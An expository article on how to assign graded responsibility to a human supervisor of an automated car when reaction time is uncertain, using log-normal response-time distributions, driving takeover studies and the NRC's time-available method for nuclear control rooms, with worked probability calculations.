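# Graded responsibility when a human supervisor's reaction time is a matter of chance

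## The problem: a supervisor who might or might not have reacted in time

Graded responsibility is the idea that a person can be responsible for an outcome to some degree, instead of fully or not at all. It matters in practice when people supervise automated systems. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, or an operator in front of an alarm panel, watches a machine do most of the work and steps in when it fails. Reaction time varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next, so one supervisor may prevent a harm that another, watching just as carefully, does not.

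The running example is an invented case. An automated car is keeping its lane when the software loses track of a stopped vehicle ahead. Once the problem becomes noticeable, the supervisor in the driver's seat has three seconds to start braking in time to prevent a collision. The supervisor starts braking only after the three seconds have passed, and the cars collide. Could the supervisor have prevented the collision?

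### Response times and their spread

The case depends on two durations, the response time and the time window. The response time runs from the moment when the need to act becomes noticeable, or an alarm sounds, to the start of the person's corrective action. The time window runs from that moment to the last instant at which starting to act would still prevent the harm, and here it is 3 seconds. Driving studies call the first takeover time and the second time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of a hundred articles, measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, meaning a turn of the wheel or a push on the brake pedal large enough to count as deliberate, and not just putting hands back on the wheel. The starting point can be harder to fix, since drivers often step in without any request from the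 car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, encountered this difficulty in recordings from real roads.

Response times vary, so they are described by a response-time distribution, a function that gives, for every duration t, the probability that the supervisor responds within t. The running example has two such distributions, one for a supervisor who is watching the road as the role requires (the attentive baseline) and one for a supervisor who is holding a phone.

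| Duration t | Attentive: response within t | Holding a phone: response within t |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 10% | 1% |
| 2.0 s | 29% | 6% |
| 2.5 s | 50% | 16% |
| 3.0 s | 68% | 30% |
| 3.5 s | 80% | 44% |
| 4.0 s | 88% | 58% |
| 5.0 s | 96% | 77% |
| 6.0 s | 99% | 89% |

The row for 3 seconds shows that, if braking within the window always works, the attentive supervisor has a 68% chance of intervening in time and the one with the phone has a 30% chance.

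The median is the time within which half of the responses come, 2.5 s for the attentive supervisor and about 3.7 s for the other supervisor. Percentiles do the same for any percentage of responses. The 80th percentile of the attentive distribution is 3.5 s, because 80% of attentive responses come within that time. The time window of 3 s is the 68th percentile of the same distribution.

Both distributions are log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the values follow the familiar symmetric bell curve. Most of the values themselves lie fairly near the middle, none can fall below zero, and there is a long tail of slow responses. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, describe such data with a middle value and a spread factor. About two thirds of the values lie between the middle value divided by the factor and the middle value multiplied by it. In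 the example, the spread on the logarithmic scale is 0.4, so the factor is e^0.4, or about 1.49, and about two thirds of attentive responses take between 1.7 and 3.7 seconds. (This proportion is unrelated to the 68% above.) The tail also raises the average to 2.7 s, a little above the median, and one attentive response in a hundred takes longer than 6.3 s.

A log-normal curve plausibly suits response times better than the ordinary bell curve because glare, surprise or tiredness could each stretch a response by some proportion of its length. Limpert and Stahel explain that many small random influences produce a bell curve when they add up and a log-normal one when they multiply. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times typically have a long right-hand tail, which is consistent with the skew of a log-normal curve. This does not mean that every set of response times is log-normal, and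 the numbers in the running example were chosen for convenience.

The 68% is ambiguous. It could mean that this supervisor would react in time on 68 of 100 such occasions, or that 68 of 100 attentive supervisors would always react in time and the other 32 never would. The curve is the same in both cases, but "could have prevented it" seems a fair description of any supervisor in the first case and false of 32 supervisors in the second. Real distributions mix variation between occasions with variation between people.

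### What a fixed limit does to the case

The simplest way to answer the question about the collision is to assume a reaction time and compare it with the 3 s window. Suppose one expert assumes 2.5 s and concludes that the supervisor could have prevented the harm. A second, somewhat more lenient expert assumes 3.5 s and concludes that the supervisor could not have. The experts can agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts about the same person and event, because 2.5 s and 3.5 s are the 50th and 80th percentiles of the same distribution. The verdict depends entirely on which percentile an expert chooses.

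Small errors about the event have the same effect. The window is usually uncertain when someone reconstructs a crash from skid marks and video. With the limit still at 2.5 s, the supervisor could not have prevented the harm if the window was 2.4 s, but could have if it was 2.6 s. An attentive supervisor's chance of reacting in time rises only from 46% to 54% between those two windows. The limit also hides far larger differences. Windows of 2.6 s and 6 s both give "could have", though an attentive supervisor would react too late almost half the time in the first and about once in seventy times in the second.

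Trying to repair the rule by fitting the limit to each supervisor makes things worse. The supervisor with the phone has a median response time of 3.7 s, which is longer than the window, so she counts as someone who "could not" have prevented the collision. The attentive supervisor has a median of 2.5 s and counts as someone who "could". If both brake too late, the rule excuses the one who was holding a phone and leaves the one who was watching the road open to blame. Any sensible method has to compare the distracted supervisor with what an attentive one would have managed, and the attentive baseline provides that comparison.

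Fixed reaction times are useful in road design. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, the standard stopping distances for American roads assume that a driver takes 2.5 s to perceive a hazard and react. This is also the median in the running example, but only by coincidence. Among drivers, 2.5 s is above the 90th percentile of reaction times, and the guide gives a mean of 1.1 s. Engineers want a figure that nearly all drivers beat, because the road then has room to spare for slow drivers.

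The same number is misleading when used to judge a single crash. At 60 miles per hour, the design stopping distance is 570 feet, while the estimate for the mean driver, who reacts sooner and brakes harder than the design assumes, is 320 feet. If an obstacle appeared 450 feet ahead, the design figure would imply that nobody could have stopped in time, while the other estimate would imply that an ordinary driver would have stopped with 130 feet left. Both figures are sound for their purpose, but neither gives the chance that a particular driver would have stopped.

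The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025), a chapter of American guidelines for road designers, gives the 2.5 s figure but adds that it "should not be viewed as a fixed human attribute". It puts the reaction time to an unexpected obstacle at 1.6 s in good visibility and at 5 s or more in poor visibility, and it lists age, glare, clutter and the driver's expectations among the factors that change it.

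One way to avoid the cut-off would be to let the verdict follow the chance, so that a 68% case gets 68% of the treatment. In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni reject the general form of this idea, that a case 60% of the way towards some legal concept should get 60% of the treatment. It requires ranking the in-between cases by how far along they are, which they think is generally impossible, and they think this impossibility explains why courts decide either/or.

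Their objection has some force in the running example, even though response times look like a favourable exception because chances can be ranked. The attentive supervisor has a 68% chance of reacting in time, compared with 30% for the one with the phone. The attentive supervisor also did the job better, so if responsibility simply rose with the chance, it would weigh most heavily on the supervisor who behaved best. Chances can help grade responsibility only if it is clear which question they are being used to answer.

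### Four things called responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. In the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) distinguishes four and illustrates three with a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. In the first sense, the guest is responsible for causing the breakage, whether through clumsiness or malice. When the host angrily asks who is responsible, the host also wants to know whom to blame, which is the second sense, and perhaps who will pay, which is the third. The fourth sense concerns the duties that come with a role, as a parent is responsible for a child's care even before anything goes wrong.

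The supervisor's duty exists before any crash. Wang and Zhou write of Level 2 systems, in which the car steers and controls its speed under a driver's supervision, that the driver "remains responsible for safe driving". The 68% chance of reacting in time has no bearing on whether the supervisor had this duty, and the supervisor with the phone was neglecting it even on the days when nothing happened. Whether it was reasonable to give anyone a job with a 32% failure rate is a fair question, but it concerns whoever designed the arrangement. Inferring blame for the crash from the duty alone ignores what the supervisor was able to do.

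The next sense of "responsible" is causing, or in this case failing to prevent, since the software and not the supervisor made the car go wrong. Timely braking would have avoided the collision, however likely or unlikely it was. Probability is relevant to what the phone contributed. It lowered the chance of timely intervention from 68% to 30%, a lost chance of 38 percentage points. Nobody can tell from the collision alone whether this supervisor would have reacted in time without the phone, because attentive supervisors also react too late in 32% of cases.

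The chance matters most for blame, but even there it is only part of the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion without any reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy. Blame also depends on what the supervisor knew and why they were looking away, which a response-time distribution doesn't show. For compensation, the relevance of the chance depends on the rule in force. The 68% is irrelevant under a rule that makes people pay for any harm their car does, whether or not they were at fault. But the 38 points are central if the rule sets the payment by the chance a person destroyed.

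### Two intuitions that pull apart

Nobody deserves blame for failing to do what they could not have done. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built an account of negligence on this idea, that responsibility requires the capacity to have done otherwise. Some philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, deny that this is true in general, citing people who act for their own reasons and seem responsible although they had no alternative. But the principle is hard to give up for a person who was trying to brake and ran out of time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) apply it to supervision in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. They write that where an extremely short time hindered the human's decision and control, "it may not be wise to blame the human" merely because the human had been given all the authority.

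The other intuition is that a real chance of preventing harm matters. In the running example, 100 attentive supervisors would prevent 68 collisions, while 100 supervisors using their phones would prevent only 30. The difference is 38 collisions, and it would be odd if the supervisors using their phones had nothing to answer for merely because most of them would have been too late. Inagaki and Sheridan express the same idea mathematically. They calculate the probability that a warning prevents an accident as a product in which one factor is the probability that the driver acts on the warning, so halving that factor halves the protection.

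The two intuitions agree at the extremes. With a window of a fifth of a second, nobody could have reacted in time and the chance of prevention was negligible; with a window of a minute, almost anybody could have. The intuitions conflict at 3 seconds. The attentive supervisor who brakes too late had a 68% chance of braking in time, so it sounds wrong to say that prevention was impossible, yet this supervisor did everything the role requires and was simply slow that day. On the first intuition, blame depends on a yes-or-no answer about whether the supervisor could have prevented the outcome, while the second allows for degrees.

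Someone judging such a case first needs the distribution of response times, measured in people in comparable situations, and then the chance of intervening within the time available. The harder choices come next: what chance counts as being able to prevent the harm, which percentile of response time to require of a supervisor, and how much one can infer from a late response about whether the person was paying attention. These choices must be made before it makes sense to turn the chance into a degree of responsibility, or to divide responsibility between the supervisor and those who built the system and put the supervisor there.

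## Measuring how long supervisors take to respond

Most of the evidence on response times comes from simulators, because researchers can't repeat the same real near-crash with many drivers. A volunteer sits in a mock-up of a self-driving car, the car hands back control, and a computer records how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. These times depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the test, including when they start and stop the clock.

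### Where the clock starts and stops

To respond, a driver has to see, hear or feel that something is wrong, work out what it means, choose what to do, move hands and feet into position, and then steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of such responses. They note that moving an arm from another task back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alarm, which helps to explain why holding a phone delays the response so much.

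Researchers stop timing the driver's response at different points. Many stop when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal to 10% of its travel, others at any input, and some at the press of a button. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 s to press the takeover button and another 3.89 s to regain control of the car. The time to regain control varied far more, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.81 s, compared with 0.62 s for the button press, and in the slowest case it took 21.2 s. Timing only to the button press therefore makes drivers appear faster and more alike than timing until they regain control.

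In the running example, response time ends when braking starts, but the danger often grows after that. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases on real roads in which a car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time left before a collision at current speeds fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that reaction time only weakly predicts how well a driver controls the car after taking over. A response-time distribution gives the chance that the supervisor starts to act in time, so whether the action would have worked needs a separate estimate.

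Choosing when to start timing is also a problem, because the software in the running example gives no alarm. Timing from the moment the automation switches off would not work. In 65.6% of the takeovers in which Wang and Zhou's drivers braked or steered, they began before that moment, so their response times would be negative.

Timing the response instead from when the hazard comes into view would include time when even an attentive supervisor had no reason to brake. The stopped vehicle may have been visible for ten seconds, but for most of that time the supervisor could expect the car to slow down by itself, as it normally does. The need to act becomes noticeable only when the car fails to slow where it usually would. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, build this idea into a computer model. Their simulated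 driver keeps predicting how the traffic will move, adds up the surprise when events depart from the predictions, and makes a new plan once the total reaches a threshold. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduced human behaviour in three kinds of conflict, including one the researchers had not used to tune it.

On a surprise-based account, response time starts at the first sign that contradicts what the driver expected. This fits the running example well, but someone has to decide what the supervisor should have expected. A supervisor who has often seen this car brake late will be surprised later than a newcomer, perhaps with good reason.

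The response time and the window can start from any of several points, provided both start from the same one. An investigator might measure the window from the moment the stopped vehicle came into clear view and get 4 s, but use a distribution of response times measured from the first surprising sign, a second later. This mismatch would raise the attentive supervisor's calculated chance of responding in time from 68% to 88%.

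### What the driving experiments found

The studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average response times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. Because that mean combines very different situations, it doesn't describe how individual drivers vary. In a typical experiment, a window of 2.72 s would be too short for a large share of the drivers, although *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that it is generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. The same article describes tests of two real cars in which the alarm came only 0.47 s and 0.56 s before the car left its lane, less time than even the fastest average response in the meta-analysis.

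Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and found that holding a device added 1.33 s to the average response time, while an alarm reduced it by 0.58 s. Drivers were 1.00 s faster the second time they had to take over. Age made no consistent difference, although older people are slower in simple reaction tests.

The effect of a handheld device matters most for the running example, where the phone adds 1.2 s to the median, but the 1.33 s estimate of that effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to adjust for other differences between the conditions. In that model, a handheld device raises the average by only 26%, from 2.15 s to 2.71 s in a typical urgent situation. If the supervisor's median rose by 26%, the chance of braking in time would fall from 68% to about 45% instead of 30%, a loss of a little over 20 percentage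 points rather than 38.

Response times also varied more in slower conditions. Across studies, the correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. In the 28 conditions that Liang and colleagues list from three studies, the standard deviation was between 26% and 61% of the average. The running example uses 42% for both supervisors, so its spread is realistic.

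Times from simulators may not hold for real cars. Liang and colleagues compared the 2.72 s with an average of 1.14 s, which they calculated from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, because the drivers and hazards may also have differed.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

People respond faster when they have less time. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average response time was 2.25 s in urgent situations, 3.03 s in intermediate ones and 3.95 s in relaxed ones. A situation counted as urgent if a collision was at most 8 s away or participants were told to react as fast as possible. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment with no urgency in which response times ranged from 1.9 s to 25.7 s.

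Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Their measured response times therefore reflect both how fast they can respond and how fast they think they need to. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and reaction times, likewise attributes the slow responses in takeover studies partly to the long time windows drivers are given.

Liang and colleagues also tabulate experiments that tested more than one window. Six of them have a separate average for each.

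| Time windows tested | Average response times |
|---|---|
| 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s |
| 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s |
| 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s |
| 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s |
| 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s |

The drivers usually responded more slowly when they had a few extra seconds, but in one experiment the extra time made almost no difference, and in another they responded slightly faster.

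Part of the effect may arise because slow responses go unrecorded. Zhang and colleagues warn that the time window puts an upper limit on recorded response times. If a crash ends the trial after 3 s, for example, the experiment can't record a 5 s response. Suppose researchers tested attentive supervisors from the running example and recorded only those who braked within 3 s. This would exclude the slowest third and lower the average response time from 2.7 s to 2.1 s, even if nobody had reacted faster.

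A distribution of response times measured with one window does not apply to another. An expert who used times from an experiment with a 10 s window would probably underestimate the chance of timely braking, while one who used times from 3 s trials and ignored the crashes would overestimate it.

Recommended takeover windows are design targets for safe and comfortable takeovers, so they don't show how fast a person would respond with only 3 s available. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend between 5 s and 15 s, which leaves 6.00 s to spare on average after a typical response of 2.65 s.

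### Slow responses and missing ones

An average also doesn't show how slow the slower responses are, and those are the most dangerous. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, tested drivers in an advanced simulator while they answered trivia questions on a tablet. They had 3, 6 or 9 s to take over, and the hazards ranged from a pedestrian to a stopped car that suddenly came into view. The 85th percentile response time was 0.14 s to 1.76 s above the average, depending on the condition. The gap tended to be larger when drivers had longer to take over and when the surroundings were less demanding. An expert therefore can't estimate the slow responses by adding a fixed margin to the average.

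Some responses can take much longer than average. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, the average was 3.98 s, but the slowest of 304 responses took 16.30 s.

Some people never respond, and according to Zhang and colleagues the published averages exclude them. Ignoring these people overstates the chance of timely intervention. If 5% of attentive supervisors would never react, the distribution levels off at 95% instead of approaching 100%, and the 68% chance in the running example falls to 64%.

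Studies can also leave out fast responses. Dinparastdjadid removed 116 of 764 responses, including those of drivers who noticed the hazard and took over before the alarm. Excluding these drivers makes sense in a study of how people react to alarms, but they did what a supervisor is supposed to do, so a distribution of response times for attentive supervisors should include them.

Recordings from real roads also have a gap. Wang and Zhou built their collection of 16,446 clips around the moments when the automation switched off, so it has no clips of drivers who should have stepped in but never did while the automation stayed on.

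Volunteers in an experiment also know that something is likely to happen. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request to take over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so later takeovers were hardly a surprise. A supervisor whose car has worked perfectly for months will probably be slower. Simulators could also make drivers respond more slowly than they would on the road, since a simulated crash hurts nobody and they have less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more for the direction of an effect than for the exact number of seconds.

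### Differences between people and between occasions

The 68% mixes differences between people with variation between occasions, and researchers can separate the two only if they record several responses from each person. *Real-Time Estimation of the Distribution of Brake Response Times* (2014) sets out a simple model for doing this, in which the logarithm of a braking time is the sum of an average for all drivers (which depends on the gap to the car ahead), an offset for each driver, and random variation between occasions. *Steering through Time* (2026) applies the same kind of model to repeated measurements of people in automated cars.

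The split makes a large difference to individuals. Suppose that half of the log-scale variance in the attentive distribution comes from lasting differences between people and half from variation between occasions. A typical supervisor would brake in time on 74% of occasions, one slower than about five in six people on only 36%, and one faster than about five in six on 95%. The figure for the whole group would still be 68%.

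Known characteristics of the driver and the situation leave much of the variation in response times unexplained. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) summarises a model built on 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments. The model predicted response times from the time window, the traffic, the lane, the driver's age and the number of earlier takeovers. These factors accounted for about 43% of the variance, and the typical error was 0.81 s. The remaining variance could come from lasting differences that nobody measured or from chance.

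Testing the same person many times changes the response time that researchers want to measure, since people are already about a second faster at their second takeover. A car that records its driver's braking could supply many responses without any test, but most would come from ordinary traffic, and people brake differently when they have time.

### Which curve to fit

The log-normal curve of the running example is a reasonable default, but it doesn't always fit. In *ViE-Take*, a collection of takeover recordings, the time to press a button on the steering wheel followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. The long tail may have been missing because pressing a button doesn't require deciding whether to brake or steer.

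Dinparastdjadid's results raise a doubt closer to the running example. When a stopped car came into view and drivers had 3 s to respond, the skewness of their response times was −0.09 in quiet surroundings and −0.48 in busy ones. Skewness is zero for a symmetric curve and positive for one with a long slow tail, and the curves in the running example have a skewness of 1.3. Dinparastdjadid's values are unreliable because there were only about 20 responses per condition, but a tight deadline could plausibly shorten the slow tail.

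The comparison below shows how much the choice of curve matters by giving each curve the same average and standard deviation as the attentive supervisor (2.7 s and 1.1 s). It includes the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a noisy but steadily growing total takes to reach a threshold, and so suits the idea that drivers act once they have accumulated enough evidence.

| Curve | Response within 3 s | Response later than 6 s |
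|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 68% | 1.4% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 67% | 1.4% |
| Normal | 60% | 0.2% |

The two skewed curves give almost the same results here. Compared with them, the normal curve lowers the chance at 3 s by several percentage points, makes a response later than 6 s about eight times rarer, and places almost 1% of responses before the hazard becomes noticeable. The difference is larger for the 16.30 s response mentioned above. With that study's average and standard deviation, the probability of a response at least that slow is about 1 in 3,000 under a log-normal curve and less than 1 in 10 billion under a normal curve.

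For a window near the middle of the distribution, an expert with enough comparable data can count the responses that came in time instead of fitting a curve. The choice of curve becomes important when the window is long and nearly everyone responds within it, because few experiments record enough slow responses to count.

### An estimate for the stopped vehicle

The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues can give a rough average response time for the running example. It gives 1.8 s for a driver who must watch the car constantly, has no other task, and faces an urgent situation with no audible or vibrating alarm. If the driver is holding a device and looking at it, the average rises to 2.5 s. The averages in the running example are much longer, at 2.7 s and 4.0 s respectively.

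But the model mixes first takeovers with later ones, and a driver facing a first takeover could be up to a second slower. The evidence for this kind of supervision is also limited. Only 62 of the 520 averages come from cars that the driver has to watch constantly, and only 34 come from conditions without a request to take over. An average between 1.8 s and 2.8 s would be defensible for the attentive supervisor. With the same spread as in the running example, a 3 s window would be long enough in 93% of cases if the average is 1.8 s and in about 65% if it is 2.8 s.

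## Calculating the chance of a timely intervention

An expert who knows the time window and has a response-time distribution can read the chance of a timely response off the curve. For the attentive supervisor and a 3 s window, that chance is 68%. The calculation takes more steps when the window is uncertain, or when the supervisor might not respond or might brake too gently to avoid the collision.

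### With a known window

For a log-normal distribution, the formula is

chance of responding in time = Φ((ln W − ln m) / s)

Here W is the window, m is the median response time and s is the log-scale spread. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and any spreadsheet can compute it. For the attentive supervisor and a 3 s window, the arithmetic is

Φ((ln 3 − ln 2.5) / 0.4) = Φ(0.46) = 68%

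Studies usually report an average and a standard deviation, which an expert must first convert to a median and a spread, s. For a log-normal distribution, s² = ln(1 + (standard deviation / average)²), and the median is the average divided by e^(s²/2). An average of 2.7 s and a standard deviation of 1.1 s give a median of 2.5 s and a spread of 0.39, which match the running example apart from rounding. Entering the 2.7 s average as the median would lower the chance of a timely intervention from 68% to 60%.

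An error in the window matters most when the window is close to a typical response time. Each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 percentage points to the attentive supervisor's chance of intervening in time when the window is around 3 s, but less than half a point when it is around 5 s.

### With an uncertain window

When the evidence fits several windows, the expert can calculate the chance for each and average the results, giving more weight to the more probable windows. Suppose that windows of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 s are equally likely. The attentive supervisor's chances are 50%, 68% and 80%, and their average is 66%. This is lower than the 68% for a window of exactly 3 s because shortening the window by half a second lowers the chance by 18 points, while lengthening it by half a second raises the chance by only 12.

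A continuous range of windows requires an integral, unless the window is also log-normal and varies independently of the response time. In that case, the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads. If the window has a median of 3 s and a log-scale spread of 0.2, so that it lies between about 2.5 and 3.7 s in two thirds of cases, the combined spread is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.45. Replacing 0.4 with 0.45 in the formula gives Φ(0.41), which is again 66%.

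Uncertainty about the window moves the chance of a timely intervention towards 50%, so for the supervisor with the phone it rises from 30% to 32%. The effect is more serious for long windows. If the median window were 6 s, the attentive supervisor's chance of being too late would rise from 1.4% to 2.5%.

### Responding at all, and braking hard enough

The full formula has two more factors:

chance of timely intervention = share who respond at all × chance of responding in time × share of timely actions that work

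Suppose that 95% of attentive supervisors respond at all and that braking prevents the collision in 90% of the cases where it starts in time. With a 3 s window, the chance of preventing the collision is 0.68 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 58%. With the uncertain window, it is 56%. If the same two percentages apply to the supervisor with the phone, their chance falls from 30% to 26%, and the lost chance shrinks from 38 percentage points to 32.

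The 95% chance of responding at all belongs in the calculation only if the response-time distribution leaves out people who never responded, since otherwise the expert counts them twice. The 90% success rate should come from people who started in time, and it probably depends on how early they started. Someone who begins braking after 1.5 s has time to correct a weak first push on the pedal, but someone who begins after 2.9 s does not. With enough data, the expert would estimate the success rate separately for early and late starts.

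### The version used in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when control room operators have to start emergency cooling before the reactor core is damaged. In 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a method for such cases, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Analysts estimate one distribution for the time required and another for the time available, then calculate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

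The time required includes the time the plant needs to reach a safe condition after the operators act. In the running example, response time ends when braking starts, and the window already allows for the time the car needs to slow down. Either convention works, as long as the expert counts the stopping time exactly once.

In one of the NRC's examples, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24 minutes, and the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35 minutes. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviations on the log scale are ln(24/20)/1.645 = 0.11 and ln(35/30)/1.645 = 0.094, which combine to 0.145. The medians differ by ln(30/20) = 0.405 on the log scale, or 2.8 combined standard deviations, so the probability of running out of time is 1 − Φ(2.8), or about 0.26%. The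 NRC rounded the inputs, simulated a million random pairs of times, and got 0.29%.

The NRC then repeated the calculation with other assumptions about the time available.

| Time available | Probability of running out of time |
|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.29% |
| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |

The four curves have the same median and 95th percentile, yet the Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, gives a probability of failure more than eight times as high as the log-normal curve does. This is because it puts 1.5% of windows below 20 minutes, while the log-normal curve puts fewer than 1 in 100,000 there. Specifying the median and 95th percentile largely constrains how often unusually long windows occur but constrains very little about the short ones that cause failures, so a 5th percentile would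 be more useful.

Besides running out of time, operators can overlook an alarm, misunderstand it, choose the wrong action or carry out the right one badly. The NRC calculates the probability of these cognitive errors separately, assuming that there is enough time. The time calculation assumes that people work at a normal pace without complications. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), where Pc is the probability of cognitive error and Pt is the probability of running out of time. Mistakes made under time pressure count as cognitive errors.

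Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022), in *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, applied the method on a scale of seconds. They imagined a worker in each of three places who has 60 s to escape from a leak of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic and corrosive gas.

| Place | Running out of time | Cognitive error | Overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 0.3% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Large hall | 26.6% | 17.4% | 39.4% |
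| Outdoor tank yard | 41.2% | 19.7% | 52.8% |

Most of the cognitive error comes from the temptation to finish the job before leaving, to which the method assigns a probability of 14%. The overall failure rate alone would not show how much a longer window would help. It would barely help in the small room, where nearly all of the risk is cognitive, but it would help a great deal in the tank yard, where the worker has to run 30 metres and lift a heavy metal pin to open the gate.

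### What the evaluation found

The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to evaluate how analysts should estimate the two distributions. The NRC's 2022 method draws on the first findings, and further reports followed in 2024. In the early work, the researchers compared several curves with recorded completion times from control rooms and found that the log-normal fitted best. They proposed a log-scale spread of 0.28 for analysts who have only a single estimate of the time required.

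That spread may be too small for quick actions. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) summarises the PNNL work and an analysis by NRC staff, and measures spread as the 95th percentile divided by the median. A log-scale spread of 0.28 gives a ratio of 1.6, and the attentive supervisor in the running example has a ratio of 1.9. The ratio reached 6 in some of the control-room data, and a preliminary analysis found the most uncertainty in actions that take less than about 20 minutes. With a ratio of 6, the attentive supervisor's chance of intervening in time would fall from 68% to 57% for a 3 s window, and from 99% to 79% for a 6 s window.

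Another problem with the recorded times, as Chang points out, is that some come from crews who first followed a wrong procedure and then corrected themselves. Using these times for Pt and then adding Pc counts part of the cognitive error twice. A similar problem would arise in the running example if an expert used response times from drivers who had first pressed the wrong pedal and also counted that mistake in the 90% success rate.

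Much less is known about the time available. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes how PNNL questioned six specialists in a workshop and two more by email. The specialists thought the time available has more sources of uncertainty than the NRC acknowledges in its method, and they asked for a new study of how to estimate its distribution. Chang recommends using a fixed value until better guidance exists. This is practical, but the NRC warns that a fixed value makes the probability of running out of time look too low. In the NRC's worked example, it lowered that probability by a factor of more than 20. An analyst who has to use a fixed value should at least repeat the calculation with a shorter one.

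One workshop participant suggested that analysts don't need a distribution when the time required is clearly longer or clearly shorter than the time available. Another specialist advised analysts to estimate the shortest and longest plausible times first and then work towards the middle, because people who start from a single figure tend to stay close to it.

### Averages and hidden connections

The common shortcut of comparing an average response time with the window can exaggerate the effect of a distraction. In the running example, the average is 2.7 s for the attentive supervisor and 4.0 s for the one with the phone. With a 3 s window, the shortcut implies that the first would always brake in time and the second never would, so the phone would appear to reduce the chance of timely braking by 100 percentage points instead of 38. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Estimating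 the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single values can mask the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions.

Averaging the window causes a similar error. If the window is 1 s on half of all occasions and 5 s on the other half, the true chance of a timely intervention is about 48%, because an attentive supervisor almost never responds within 1 s. Using the average window of 3 s gives 68%.

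Even with full distributions, the result can be wrong if the response time and the window are connected. Fog can shorten the window and slow the response at the same time. But people also tend to respond faster when they can see that time is short. Chang notes that operators in a nuclear plant can even change the window themselves, for example by adjusting the flow of water to the steam generators.

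If ρ is the correlation between the two times on the log scale, the combined spread in the running example becomes √(0.4² + 0.2² − 2ρ × 0.4 × 0.2). A correlation of −0.5, as fog might produce, lowers the attentive supervisor's chance only slightly, from 66% to 63%, and a correlation of +0.5 raises it to 70%. With a median window of 6 s, correlation changes the probability of failure proportionally more. That probability is 2.5% when the times are independent, 4.9% when the correlation is −0.5, and 0.6% when it is +0.5.

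Assuming independence can overstate the chance of a timely intervention when there are two supervisors. Suppose a second attentive supervisor sits beside the first with a separate brake pedal, and each has a 68% chance of braking in time. If their responses were independent, at least one would brake in time in about 90% of cases. But the same low sun could dazzle both of them. Suppose glare occurs half the time, and each supervisor has a 40% chance of braking in time in glare and a 96% chance otherwise. Each still has a 68% chance overall, but at least one would brake in time in only about 82% of cases, even if their responses were independent within each condition.

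In its discussion of second chances to correct a mistake, the NRC writes that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". Chang lists five connections that analysts check when one failure might make another more likely. The two actions may involve the same system, people, place or procedure, or happen close together in time. Two supervisors in one car share all of these except the people. They may also respond more slowly because each expects the other to brake, a possibility that the glare example leaves out.

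### Small samples and false precision

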